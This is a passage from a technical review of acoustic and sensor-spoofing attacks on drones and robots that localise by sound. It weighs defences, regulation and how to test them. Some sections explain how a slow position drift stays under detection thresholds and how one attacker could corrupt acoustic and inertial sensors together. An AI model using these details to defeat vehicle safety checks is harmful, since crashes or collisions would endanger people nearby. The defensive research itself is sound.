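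Jeong and colleagues confirmed this by adding simulated resonance to the readings of a real drone as it hovered 2 m up. The drone crashed when the false signal included the normal jitter, but not when the signal's timing was perfectly even. In simulation, 80 microseconds of jitter was enough to cause a crash through the gyroscope, and 6 microseconds through the accelerometer. A filter can therefore pass a software-only test, where the timing is perfect, and fail on the real board. Jitter is hard to reduce because it has several sources, including task scheduling and mismatched clocks.

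Deliberately random sampling has a similar drawback. It stops an attacker from choosing a steady false reading, but like jitter, it spreads the resonance over more frequencies, which Jeong and colleagues found makes a crash easier to cause. It may suit a parked robot that an attacker wants to steer, but it is a poor choice for a drone whose main danger is falling.

### The direction of the loudspeaker

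An outside loudspeaker has a fixed place in the room, and a microphone array can use this to detect or suppress it. If two microphones are 30 cm apart, a sound travelling along the line between them reaches the far one

$$\frac{0.30}{343}\ \text{s}\approx 0.87\ \text{ms}$$

after the near one. A sound from the side reaches both at once. When the drone turns, this delay changes for the loudspeaker but not for the direct sound of the rotors, which turn with the microphones. The drone could therefore turn on the spot and look for a sound whose delay follows its heading. The rotors' echoes from the walls also follow the heading, so the search would work best at frequencies where the rotors make little sound.

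To suppress the attacker's direct sound, the drone could delay the near microphone's recording by 0.87 ms and subtract it from the far one's. The subtraction also changes sounds from other directions. A tone of frequency $f$ that reaches both microphones at once keeps

$$2\left|\sin(\pi f\times 0.00087)\right|$$

times its original amplitude. For the self-noise localiser's highest tone, at 141 Hz, this is 0.75, but for its lowest, at 23 Hz, it is only 0.13. Meanwhile, the subtraction makes the microphones' own noise about 1.4 times as strong. A wider array would preserve the low tones better.

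Echoes can distort the measured direction of a sound by shifting its phase at each microphone. An echo half as strong as the direct sound can shift the phase by up to 30 degrees. Opposite shifts at two microphones can make the measured phase difference wrong by up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle. At 200 Hz, that is 0.83 ms, so a sound from the end of the array could seem to come almost from the side. At 2 kHz, the error is only 0.08 ms, but microphones 30 cm apart give ambiguous phases above about 570 Hz. A click would avoid the problem because its direct sound arrives before the echoes. The attack on the self-noise localiser uses steady tones, whose direct sound arrives without echoes only when they start.

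Rotor noise makes filtering by direction even harder. A drone with bearing errors as large as SonicFly's in flight could still detect an outside sound, but could hardly use the sound's direction to remove it.

With eight microphones, suppression need not depend on a clean direction. At each frequency, a single loudspeaker produces one pattern of strengths and phases across the array, and the pattern includes the echoes. If $\mathbf{q}$ is this pattern and $\mathbf{x}'$ lists the recorded signals, the drone can calculate

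$$\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{q}\,\frac{\mathbf{q}^{H}\mathbf{x}'}{\mathbf{q}^{H}\mathbf{q}},$$

where $H$ marks the transposed and conjugated list, used to measure how much of the pattern the recording contains. The calculation removes everything that matches the pattern and leaves seven of the eight independent combinations of microphone signals. However, it also removes any of the drone's own sound that matches, and the pattern changes whenever the drone moves. Each extra loudspeaker with its own signal costs another combination, and eight of them would leave nothing. Shor and colleagues simulated a suitable array but did not test this kind of defence.

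### Cleaning the recording

For the self-noise localiser, a low-pass filter may be the simplest defence. If the rotors produce nothing above 141 Hz, removing the higher frequencies would take out 79 of the attacker's 83 tones without affecting the drone's own sound. The attacker could respond by putting all the permitted power into the other four. Repeating the attack with only those four tones would show how much the filter helps.

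More elaborate methods, called purification, use a neural network to turn an attacked input back into a clean one. In diffusion-based purification, the computer first adds random noise and then removes it in small steps, using a network trained on clean examples. If $x$ is the clean input, $p$ the attack and $\varepsilon$ the noise, the first stage produces

$$\sqrt{a}\,(x+p)+\sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon,$$

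where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller $a$ adds more noise and preserves less of the recording. The method depends on $p$ being much weaker than the useful detail in $x$, so that the noise drowns one but not the other.

That assumption is doubtful for a self-noise localiser, whose useful detail is in the echoes. In the earlier example with a wall 2 m away, a loudspeaker at 10 m was 11 dB stronger than the wall's echo at low throttle. Noise strong enough to mask the loudspeaker would therefore mask the echo too. Purification might still work if the network learns how the rotors should sound in that room, but it would rebuild the echoes largely from its training and might fill in a plausible echo for the wrong position.

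The cleaning network can also be attacked. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech denoisers and left the speech less intelligible than it was before cleaning, even in recordings with hardly any background noise. One network seemed to resist, but only because its gradients grew so large ($10^{30}$ or more) that the search for an attack became unstable. The researchers do not count this as real protection, since attackers can often get round such problems. They also found that larger networks were no safer.

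Schwarzer and colleagues designed each hidden sound for a single known utterance, and sounds meant to work on many utterances did little harm. This is reassuring for a localiser in one respect, because an attacker would need one sound that works at many positions. But rotor noise is much more repetitive than speech, so an attacker can predict it better. Because attacks transferred poorly between the speech networks, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest combining several networks or switching between them at random.

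### Retraining the localiser

In adversarial training, engineers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p}\ \|F_\theta(x+p)-y\|^2\Big].$$

The inner part finds a damaging sound $p$ within the limits, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error that sound causes. As the weights change, old attacks become less effective and the trainer has to find new ones. One full search was estimated earlier to take 3.7 days, so fifty would take half a year. A trainer would therefore have to use fewer steps and a small part of the data.

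Randomised smoothing leaves the attacker's sound in place but makes the model less sensitive to it. The computer adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and combines the answers. This gives a mathematical guarantee. If a coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation of total size $\|p\|$ can move the averaged coordinate by at most

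$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|p\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes.

The guarantee is weak for a localiser. With $\sigma=0.1$, the strongest noise in the attack study, it keeps the shift in the estimated position below a tenth of the room only if the total size of the adversarial change is below 0.025. Spread evenly over the 8,200 numbers in the original localiser's input, that is less than 0.0003 each. Smoothing may work better than its guarantee, but in the earlier noise test, noise this strong made the clean estimates worse and hardly reduced the error under the strongest attack. Shor and colleagues did not average over many noisy copies, though, so they did not fully test smoothing.

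Evidence from other audio tasks is also limited. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work on smoothing from 2019 and 2021 and on adversarial training from 2021. In their own test, a single addition of white noise partly restored the speech, but only when the noise was strong enough to harm normal performance.

*T-ADD* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a side-by-side comparison from radio, using a simulated line of eight antennas and a network that estimates a transmitter's direction. The geometry resembles that of a microphone array, but the simulation has no room echoes, and the attacker changes the network's input directly. The T-ADD purifier is a separate network trained on pairs of clean and attacked inputs. The table gives results for one type of radio signal absent from the purifier's training. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 2 degrees of the true direction. MIM is a version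 of PGD that carries over part of each step into the next.

| Defence | Correct under PGD | Correct under MIM | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.40 ms |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.40 ms |
| Randomised smoothing | 72.7% | 0.6% | 42.39 ms |
| T-ADD purification | 98.0% | 99.2% | 14.06 ms |

Adversarial training and smoothing seemed useful against PGD but nearly useless against MIM, a closely related attack. Adversarial training did, however, reduce the average error under MIM from 6.3 degrees to 4.1, while smoothing raised it to 9.9. With two transmitters and no attack, the undefended model was always correct, the adversarially trained model was correct only about 57% of the time, and the smoothed model was never correct. These defences might similarly reduce the accuracy of a localiser that has to separate four rotors and their echoes.

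T-ADD's results are impressive, particularly because its training included no MIM attacks. But Zheng and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the purifier and the direction finder together, so we can't tell from the 99.2% how well T-ADD would work against an attacker who knew it was in use. The 14 ms it takes would be acceptable next to a 0.34-second recording, but that was measured on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a drone's computer would be slower.

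### A jump and a drift

A vehicle can also compare the acoustic position with the position predicted from the movement that its inertial sensors (the gyroscope and accelerometer) measure. A large difference suggests a fault or an attack.

Suppose a drone hangs from a stand at position 0, so its inertial sensors correctly indicate no movement. Ten times a second, its software compares the acoustic position $z$ with the predicted position $\hat{x}$. It rejects $z$ if the two differ by more than 0.5 m. Otherwise, it moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the measurement:

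$$\hat{x}\leftarrow\hat{x}+0.2\,(z-\hat{x}).$$

| False signal | Acoustic position | Predicted position | Difference | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 3.00 m | 0 m | 3.00 m, rejected | 0 m |
| Drift, step 1 | 0.03 m | 0 m | 0.03 m | 0.006 m |
| Drift, step 2 | 0.06 m | 0.006 m | 0.054 m | 0.017 m |
| Drift, step 10 | 0.30 m | 0.17 m | 0.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Drift, step 100 | 3.00 m | 2.85 m | 0.15 m | 2.88 m |

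The check rejects the 3 m jump at once. With a drift of 3 cm per step, the estimate follows the measurements so closely that the difference between them never exceeds $0.03/0.2=0.15$ m. After ten seconds, the estimate is wrong by 2.88 m and no measurement has failed the check. In flight, the drone's controller would try to correct this false displacement and move the drone almost 3 m the other way. An attacker who knew the settings could use a drift of up to 10 cm per step.

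A tighter limit would slow the attacker but reject more genuine measurements. If the localiser's error from a single heading is about 40 cm, or 28 cm along each axis, and errors are normally distributed, a limit of 0.5 m would reject roughly 8% of genuine measurements. A limit of 1 m would reject about one in 2,400, but would let through twice as much drift.

The software could also add up the differences over time. Suppose it ignores the first 5 cm of each difference and raises an alarm when the remainders total 1 m. The drift of 3 cm per step would set off the alarm after 16 steps, when the estimate is wrong by 36 cm. At 1 cm per step, the difference never exceeds 5 cm, so the alarm would never go off, and the attacker would need about 30 seconds to add 3 m. In that time, an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² would throw a purely inertial position estimate off by 4.5 m, so the software can't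 distinguish such a slow drift from inertial sensor error.

Published work on drones agrees with this example. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that detectors of this type respond well to sudden changes but miss slow drift until it has built up. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of drone sensor faults, describes drift and a "stuck" sensor, whose output stays constant, as particularly challenging.

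The successful targeted attack by Shor and colleagues would look like a stuck sensor, because the localiser reported roughly the same place wherever the drone was. Comparing positions would reveal this once the drone had flown far enough. If an untargeted attack made the position jump around, the check would reject most of the estimates, so the attack would amount to jamming. To cause a slow drift, the attacker would need a series of sounds that move the estimate in small steps, and Shor and colleagues did not attempt this. Drift looks easier to cause with false echoes, because an attacker who controls the delay can change the measured distance gradually.

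A trustworthy second source of position can stop the drift from growing. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates a slow satellite-positioning attack on a group of drones, some of which have an independent absolute reference. Those drones kept their position error to 0.45 m whatever the rate of drift. The others corrected their positions using measured distances between drones, and their error was 0.56 m. The method needs a reference that the attacker has not also corrupted, and a drone flying alone has no neighbours to measure distances to.

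### Monitoring and recovery

Hongjun Choi and colleagues (2018) developed a monitor that detects attacks on robotic vehicles by comparing the sensors' readings with the movement expected from the vehicle's controls. SAVIOR (2020), by Quinonez and colleagues, detects attacks using physical laws of motion. Jeong and colleagues point out that neither system keeps the drone flying once it detects an attack. They add that existing recovery systems work for only a few seconds or need other sensors that still work.

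UnRocker cleans the readings of a resonating gyroscope or accelerometer without using other sensors. Its denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses a noisy signal and reconstructs a clean one, processes about one second of readings at a time. It was trained on simulated attacks because recording millions of real ones would have taken too long.

The most realistic test of UnRocker used a flying drone with a small Bluetooth loudspeaker attached and two sets of motion sensors with different resonances. The drone flew on the unaffected gyroscope while UnRocker cleaned the readings of the other, reducing their error from 0.71 to 0.044 radians per second (about 2.5 degrees per second). This shows that the cleaning works on real sound, but the cleaned readings did not control the drone.

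Jeong and colleagues tested flight control in a simulation with a real flight controller. When UnRocker cleaned the accelerometer readings, the drone visited every planned waypoint, while drones without recovery crashed. When it cleaned the gyroscope readings, the drone recovered briefly and then crashed. Gyroscope readings had to arrive within 24 ms, but sending them to a separate computer and back took 30 ms. Delaying normal readings by 30 ms caused similar instability, so the delay was at least part of the problem. Running the cleaning network on a computer on the drone might solve this, but the network would have to be fast as well as accurate.

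Newer systems focus more on what the drone does after it detects an attack. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a system that detects a mismatch between the drone's control actions and its satellite position, then replaces the false readings with predictions from a physical model. The paper lists protecting the recovery software from adversarial inputs as a research challenge. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) aims to guarantee safe flight under sensor attack. Its experiments include a real drone, but its theory is for linear systems and applies to drones only through a simplified model.

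*ARMOR* (2025) trains the flight controller to cope with false readings. With the gyroscope under attack, 83% of flights succeeded and none crashed, whereas one comparison controller succeeded in 32% and crashed in 60%. RARL, an existing method that trains the controller against a simulated adversary, succeeded in 78% with no crashes, so ARMOR improved on it by five percentage points. ARMOR also outperformed both alternatives under slow drifts in satellite positioning.

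Predictions become less reliable the longer a vehicle depends on them. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that recovery methods based on a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine predictions and measurements, performed worse in long attacks and in attacks on several sensors. The paper's own method did better, but only in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. This kind of recovery may give a drone time to land, but there is less reason to expect it to support a long flight.

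Gimbals remain hard to protect. Li and colleagues say existing software detectors don't suit them well, because Banshee causes large, rapid movements and stabilisation needs very frequent readings. A second sensor doesn't always help, since the same sound may disturb both.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attack was designed for an undefended system. For example, one check in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) accepts any reported loss of radio signal within a plausible range. An attacker who knew the range kept every false report inside it, so the check rejected none, even when the attacker tried to understate the loss threefold. Another check, which measures how far a report departs from an expected value, caught 77% of attacks at their start when the loss was understated by just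 2%.

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows how the vehicle moves, how the controller works and what the alarm threshold is. It defines an attack as stealthy if the resulting deviation stays within the detector's tolerance, as it does with the slow drift.

For a localiser, the tester should optimise the attack through the whole chain:

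$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big\|F(T_r(x+q*p))-y\big\|^2\Big]\quad\text{while}\quad D(x+q*p)\le\tau.$$

Here $q*p$ is the attacker's sound after it has travelled through the room, $T_r$ is the cleaning step with its random choices $r$, and $F$ is the localiser. $D$ is the monitor's alarm score and $\tau$ is its threshold. Averaging over $r$ prevents one lucky draw from making a randomised defence look stronger than it is.

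The tester also has to check that the search for an attack works. If a black-box attack does more damage than the white-box one, the white-box search is probably following misleading gradients, as may have happened with the unstable speech network. Raising the loudness limit should eventually raise the error to the level of random guessing, and if it doesn't, the search is probably failing.

By this standard, UnRocker's test is only partly adaptive. Jeong and colleagues shifted the attack's frequency by 100 Hz and varied its strength, and the remaining errors stayed within the range of normal readings. They did not optimise a sound against the autoencoder. They argue that an attacker could hardly control a flying drone's readings precisely enough to do this, which is plausible for a distant loudspeaker but less so for a device attached to the frame.

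| Defence | Attack it can answer | Best evidence discussed here | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding and damping | Sound that shakes motion sensors | Physical reasoning | A louder or closer source; no use for microphones |
| Low-pass filter on motion sensors | Resonance that appears as a fast signal | Simulated attacks; drones still crashed | Jitter spreads the false signal into the range that the filter passes |
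| Random sampling | A chosen false reading | Drone experiments | A crash becomes easier to cause |
| Suppression with a microphone array | Sound from one outside loudspeaker | Calculation only | Echoes, rotor noise, movement or several loudspeakers |
| Rotor phase modulation | Sound that repeats in step with the rotors | Simulated self-noise localiser | A sound that varies |
| Purification | Sound designed against a trained model | Simulated radio direction finding | An attack designed to pass through the purifier |
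| Adversarial training | Attacks like those used in training | Simulated radio direction finding | A different attack; lower normal accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | Very weak designed sound | Simulated radio direction finding | A stronger attack; lower normal accuracy |
| Comparison with inertial sensors | Jumps and stuck positions, whatever their cause | Worked example and work on other drone sensors | A slow drift |
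| Independent position reference | Slow drift | Simulated satellite-positioning attack | An attack on the reference too |
| UnRocker | Resonance in motion sensors | Real sound on a flying drone, without control; simulated flight with control | Too slow for the gyroscope in the tested set-up |

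## Judging whether the whole vehicle is safe

Whether a defence is good enough depends on how the vehicle moves in response to any remaining position error, how much space it has, and which other sensors it can rely on. Some error may therefore be acceptable, but in some cases even removing nearly all of it may not make the vehicle safe.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong movement

Suppose a drone is hovering at position 0, as intended, when an attack adds 1 m to every reading from its localiser. The controller receives a position of +1 m and flies the drone left to correct it. If the controller sets the speed, in metres per second, to half the measured distance from 0, the flight goes as follows.

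| Time | Reading | Speed to the left | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +1.00 m | 0.50 m/s | 0 m |
| 2 s | +0.37 m | 0.18 m/s | −0.63 m |
| 4 s | +0.14 m | 0.07 m/s | −0.86 m |
| 10 s | +0.01 m | almost 0 | −0.99 m |

The drone settles at −1 m, where the false reading is 0. Its log would show a brief disturbance and then a perfect hover, so a tester has to measure the position from outside the drone, for instance with cameras on the walls. Checking the acoustic readings against the inertial sensors might catch a sudden 1 m jump, but not a slow drift, as in the earlier example.

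A constant error is a fairly mild case, because the reading still changes correctly when the drone moves. In the successful targeted attack by Shor and colleagues, the localiser gave roughly the same position wherever the drone was. If the reading stays at +1 m, the controller flies the drone left at 0.5 m/s until it hits a wall 4 m away, eight seconds later. If $g(x)$ is the reading at true position $x$, the drone settles where $g(x)$ equals the target position, provided $g$ increases there. If $g$ decreases there, each correction makes the apparent error larger and the drone speeds up in the wrong direction.

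Two attacks with the same average error can therefore have very different consequences. Shor and colleagues calculated the error separately at each position, and their maps show its size but not its direction. They could also use the localiser's outputs at their test positions as a lookup table for a simulated flight. At each step, the program would look up the false position, let a controller respond and move the simulated drone.

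### Clearance and stopping distance

Shor and colleagues scaled their coordinates to run from 0 to 1. If both coordinates span 10 m, the average error is about 0.5 m without an attack, 3.7 m under the strongest attack and 0.6 m after perturbation recovery. Their simulated drone is large, with rotors about 1 m from its centre. The table shows the clearance that would remain if the drone moved the full error distance straight towards the obstacle.

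| Situation | Clearance at the correct position | No attack | Strongest attack | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room, to the nearest wall | 4.0 m | 3.5 m | 0.3 m | 3.4 m |
| A person 2 m from the drone's centre | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | collision | 0.4 m |
| Middle of a corridor 3 m wide | 0.5 m | 1 cm | collision | collision |

In the middle of the room, the drone might just stay clear of the wall under an average attack, but the localiser is not accurate enough for the corridor even without an attack. Averages also hide the larger errors. The clean error in this room has a standard deviation of about 0.33 m, so an error of 1 m is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A reviewer who looked only at the difference between clean and attacked results could miss that the vehicle was already unsafe without an attack.

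Recovery takes about 5.5 seconds by the shortest of the earlier estimates for the published method. A drone flying at 2 m/s covers 11 m in that time, more than the length of the room. It could not use the recovery on the move anyway, because the method requires it to hold still. It would first have to detect the attack and stop, which takes a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time to detect the attack and $a$ the braking deceleration. If detection takes one second and the drone brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 2 m before braking and 0.7 m while braking. To stop within the 1 m that separates it from the person in the table, it could fly no faster than 0.87 m/s. If ordinary localisation error has already used up half of that metre, the limit falls to 0.46 m/s.

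After stopping, the drone has to hover for 5.5 seconds without its localiser. If it relied on its accelerometer alone, an error of 0.1 m/s² would move it 1.5 m in that time. Recovery can therefore make the drone safer only if the drone has another way to hold its position.

### One sound, two sensors

Designers often add a second sensor so that the vehicle can survive the failure of the first. This helps less if a single event can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each sensor fails, by giving a dangerous reading, in one attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in one attack out of 10,000. If half of the attacks that make the first sensor fail also make the second fail, both fail in one attack out of 200, which is 50 times as often.

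*Flight Recovery of MAVs with Compromised IMU* (2018), a paper on small drones, says that engineers once considered redundancy an adequate answer to sensor spoofing, but that an acoustic attack could make several inertial sensors fail by using the resonant frequency of each. The paper's solution is to identify the failed sensors, stop using them, and work out the drone's tilt from its position and heading instead.

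With this solution, a drone that gets its position from sound relies on that position to stay level when sound corrupts its gyroscope. It also relies on its inertial readings to detect the error when sound corrupts its position. Each defence works against an attack on one sensor, but neither helps if the attacker disturbs both. It may also be hard to tell which sensor has failed, because a twitching drone could have a compromised inertial sensor or a faulty position sensor, according to the 2018 paper.

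One attacker could play both kinds of sound at once. A single loudspeaker might be enough if the accelerometer resonates at an audible frequency, but a gyroscope that resonates at an ultrasonic frequency might require a second. The attacker could also try to make the two false readings agree. If the acoustic position drifts at 0.3 m/s, the attacker must add a false speed of 0.3 m/s to the inertial estimate, which a false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² does in three seconds. The accelerometers tested by Trippel and colleagues often gave much larger false readings, but holding such a small one steady on a moving drone would be far harder than producing a large one.

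Nobody seems to have demonstrated this combined attack on an acoustic localiser and the inertial sensors of the same vehicle. We infer that it is possible from attacks on each part, and the attack on the localiser has worked only in simulation. The closest precedent is work by Nashimoto and colleagues. *Light Commands* (2020), a paper on controlling voice assistants with lasers, says they showed that sound could be used to attack software combining accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers. None of those sensors is a microphone, but the result shows that combining several sensors does not in itself protect against attack by sound.

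A better second source depends on something that sound does not affect. Radio positioning measures the timing of radio signals, and a camera measures light, so a loudspeaker would not directly change either measurement. But the sources may still share a part, such as a gyroscope, which a stabilised camera relies on and the software that combines all the measurements may also use. Li and colleagues suggest comparing a gimbal's motion sensor with movement calculated from the camera's images, but warn that a sophisticated attacker could falsify both so that they agree.

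Li and colleagues also describe limiting how fast the gimbal turns when the system detects an attack. This lowered the attack's success rate in their tests and does not depend on finding the correct reading. A drone could similarly slow down whenever its position sources disagree. Slowing down would reduce the distance in the stopping calculation and give an operator more time to take over, though it would not correct the position.

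### Ranking the evidence

Tests of these attacks range from calculations at fixed positions to real flights. The table orders them roughly by how much they can show about the safety of the whole vehicle.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation at fixed positions | Error at each position | Movement, real sound and real sensors | The attack by Shor and colleagues |
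| Closed-loop simulation, in which each error affects the next movement | The resulting flight path | Real sound, and usually real sensors | Jeong and colleagues' simulated flights with a real flight controller |
| Bench test | The response of real sensors to real sound | Free movement, and often wind and rotor noise | The loudspeaker test by Li and colleagues |
| Flight | What happens to the vehicle | Any conditions the testers did not fly in | Son and colleagues' two drones, one of which fell |

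The order of the two middle rows is debatable. A bench test uses real sound, while a closed-loop simulation shows where the drone would go, so a strong case needs both. How the sound reaches the vehicle also matters in any test. Son and colleagues and Li and colleagues both attached the sound source to the drone, so their flights are weak evidence of what an attacker on the ground could do.

All the evidence on attacks against self-noise localisation comes from the first row, but the evidence on attacks against ultrasonic rangefinders includes real collisions with the Tesla that Yan and colleagues jammed. A reviewer should therefore not give all acoustic attacks a single grade.

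### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues tested the physical consequences of a visual attack on drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each picture and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracking software draw a smaller box. The drone then flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

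If the drone starts 12 m away and the box shrinks to half its normal height, the drone has to fly to 6 m to restore the original size. If the box is half its normal height at every distance, the drone stops there. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a pattern that makes the software choose a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approaches. As in the hover example, the consequence depends on how the error changes as the vehicle moves.

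They measured success in two ways. The open-loop score is the share of video frames in which the software confidently draws a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over several thresholds. The closed-loop score is the share of trials in which the drone ends within a set distance of the attacker: 9 m for capturing it with a net gun, 6 m for attacking its cameras with a projector, and 0.5 m for hitting it.

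Open-loop and closed-loop scores can give very different impressions. For one tracking program, the progressive pattern raised the open-loop score only from 44.3% to 50.8%, but it raised closed-loop success at 0.5 m from 0% to 100%. A reviewer who saw only the open-loop scores would think the new pattern hardly mattered. A smaller average error in a localiser could be misleading in the same way.

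The closed-loop figures also need careful interpretation. A person carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size, which approximates a flight but leaves out speed, braking and wind. The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. If the distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were within 9 m, and trials from those distances would have met the net-gun criterion without an attack. The 0.5 m result does not have this problem.

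Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how the drones' tracking software worked. One of the umbrellas they had made fooled all three.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already within it | already within it | 60% |
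| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already within it | already within it | 80% |

These rates are rough because each comes from only ten flights, and they cover only flights with the adversarial umbrella. Flights with an ordinary umbrella would show how much of the effect comes from the pattern. But a screen recording from one Mini 4 Pro flight shows the software's box shrinking before the drone approached, which supports the explanation. Xie and colleagues also captured a drone with a net gun and hit another with the umbrella, so they demonstrated two of the three physical consequences rather than only measuring distances. They did not carry out the third, the attack on the drone's sensors.

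An equivalent acoustic test would fly the drone on its own localiser while a loudspeaker played the attack from a realistic distance. The testers would measure how close the drone came to walls and to a dummy person, whether it stopped, and how long it took to stop. They would repeat the flights without sound and with ordinary noise of the same loudness. Xie and colleagues used markers on the ground to measure horizontal distance but took the height from the drone's own controls. In an acoustic test, the testers should measure height externally too, because the sound might affect the drone's height sensor.

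### How urgent is it?

There are fairly strong reasons to treat this as a minor problem. Few vehicles depend on acoustic localisation, and the only published attack on self-noise localisation assumes the attacker has the network's weights and a perfect model of the room. Attacks on motion sensors also have practical limits. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes attacks on gyroscopes as needing powerful loudspeakers and having very limited range. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) cites experiments by Sathaye and colleagues, who found it challenging to take control of a drone by spoofing its sensors and had to adjust the false signal in real time.

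The main reason to act early is that hardware defences would be more expensive to add later. Li and colleagues say they are practical mainly in new designs. A manufacturer can compare chips and mounts cheaply during design, but would have to recall thousands of drones to replace them later. An attack's limited range is also less reassuring if something can bring the drone closer. Xie and colleagues list acoustic attacks among those that their umbrella could make easier by drawing a drone closer, and halving the drone's distance from the attacker's loudspeaker, from 12 m to 6 m, raises the sound level at the drone by 6 dB.

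These arguments apply to different decisions. An operator whose drones use satellite positioning and cameras need not worry about the attack on self-noise localisation, though testing the gyroscopes for resonance would still be worthwhile. A company designing an indoor drone around acoustic localisation has to choose its backup sensors now. The lack of real attacks is a weak reason for it to delay, because hardly any such drones exist to attack.

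### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering adversarial sound. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion", which the Act defines as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The attack on the self-noise localiser fits this description well.

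Article 15 does not mention sound or sensors. A resonating gyroscope is not an AI model, so it would come under its more general requirements for resilience to faults and to outsiders who exploit weaknesses. The article suggests technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require developers to show that a single attack cannot disable both the main system and its backup.

It also does not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. An AI system in a product counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU laws, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) stress that a product must meet all the conditions, and that consumer products can qualify.

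Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists product laws covering motor vehicles and, as the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows, unmanned aircraft. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. However, the Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Article 15 therefore influences future drone rules indirectly but places no immediate duty on drone developers.

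The same regulation moved machinery into Section B, which could affect wheeled robots in factories and warehouses. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties for AI in products that the act covers directly begin on the same date. Systems already on the market by then come under the act only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A design with an acoustic weakness could therefore stay on sale for years without an Article 15 assessment.

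People may dispute whether a localiser is a safety component. Under the 2026 regulation, a component solely for automation or convenience does not have a safety function. But the regulation's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. If a false position can cause a drone to hit someone, the developer should have to explain why the localiser does not meet that part of the definition.

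*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which sets EU product requirements for drones, forbids the sale of drones it covers if they endanger people, animals or property. It also requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall a drone that breaks the rules. Its definitions and manufacturers' duties mention sound only as noise that a drone makes, and do not mention acoustic attacks.

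The regulation does not apply to drones intended exclusively for indoor use, where self-noise localisation makes most sense, so their makers have to find out which other product laws apply. Manufacturers may update the software of drones already on the market only if the update does not affect their compliance. They can still fix a vulnerability, but they should check that a new filter or flight limit does not break another requirement.

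The main cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation No. 155 (UNECE R155), which the EU has required for all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and must assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type. The regulation's original list of threats includes manipulating the data a sensor collects, with a magnet as the example, but does not mention sound. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to assess cybersecurity risks during design, production and use, but does not list attacks. Manufacturers often use it to support their case under R155. An assessor should check for amendments to both.

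None of these texts, in the versions described here, explicitly mentions acoustic attacks on a vehicle's sensors. Manufacturers still have to consider them, because a risk assessment has to cover credible threats whether or not a regulation lists them, but the omission leaves much to the assessor's judgement. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity and aim to inform the standards and benchmarks that will have to make those provisions measurable.

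### What a reviewer should ask for

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, asks for documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and for reports of tests under difficult conditions. A developer could meet this with a white-noise test, which reveals little about designed sound. For a vehicle that uses acoustic localisation, a reviewer should ask for more specific evidence:

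1. A description of the attacker in each test, including what they know, where the loudspeakers stand, and how loud the sound is both at the loudspeaker and at the vehicle's sensors.
2. Position errors in metres, with their direction and the largest values as well as the average. The results should include a comparison with a localiser that always reports the best fixed position.
3. The same tests with no added sound, with ordinary noise and with random tones at the attack's loudness, so that the effect of the design is clear.
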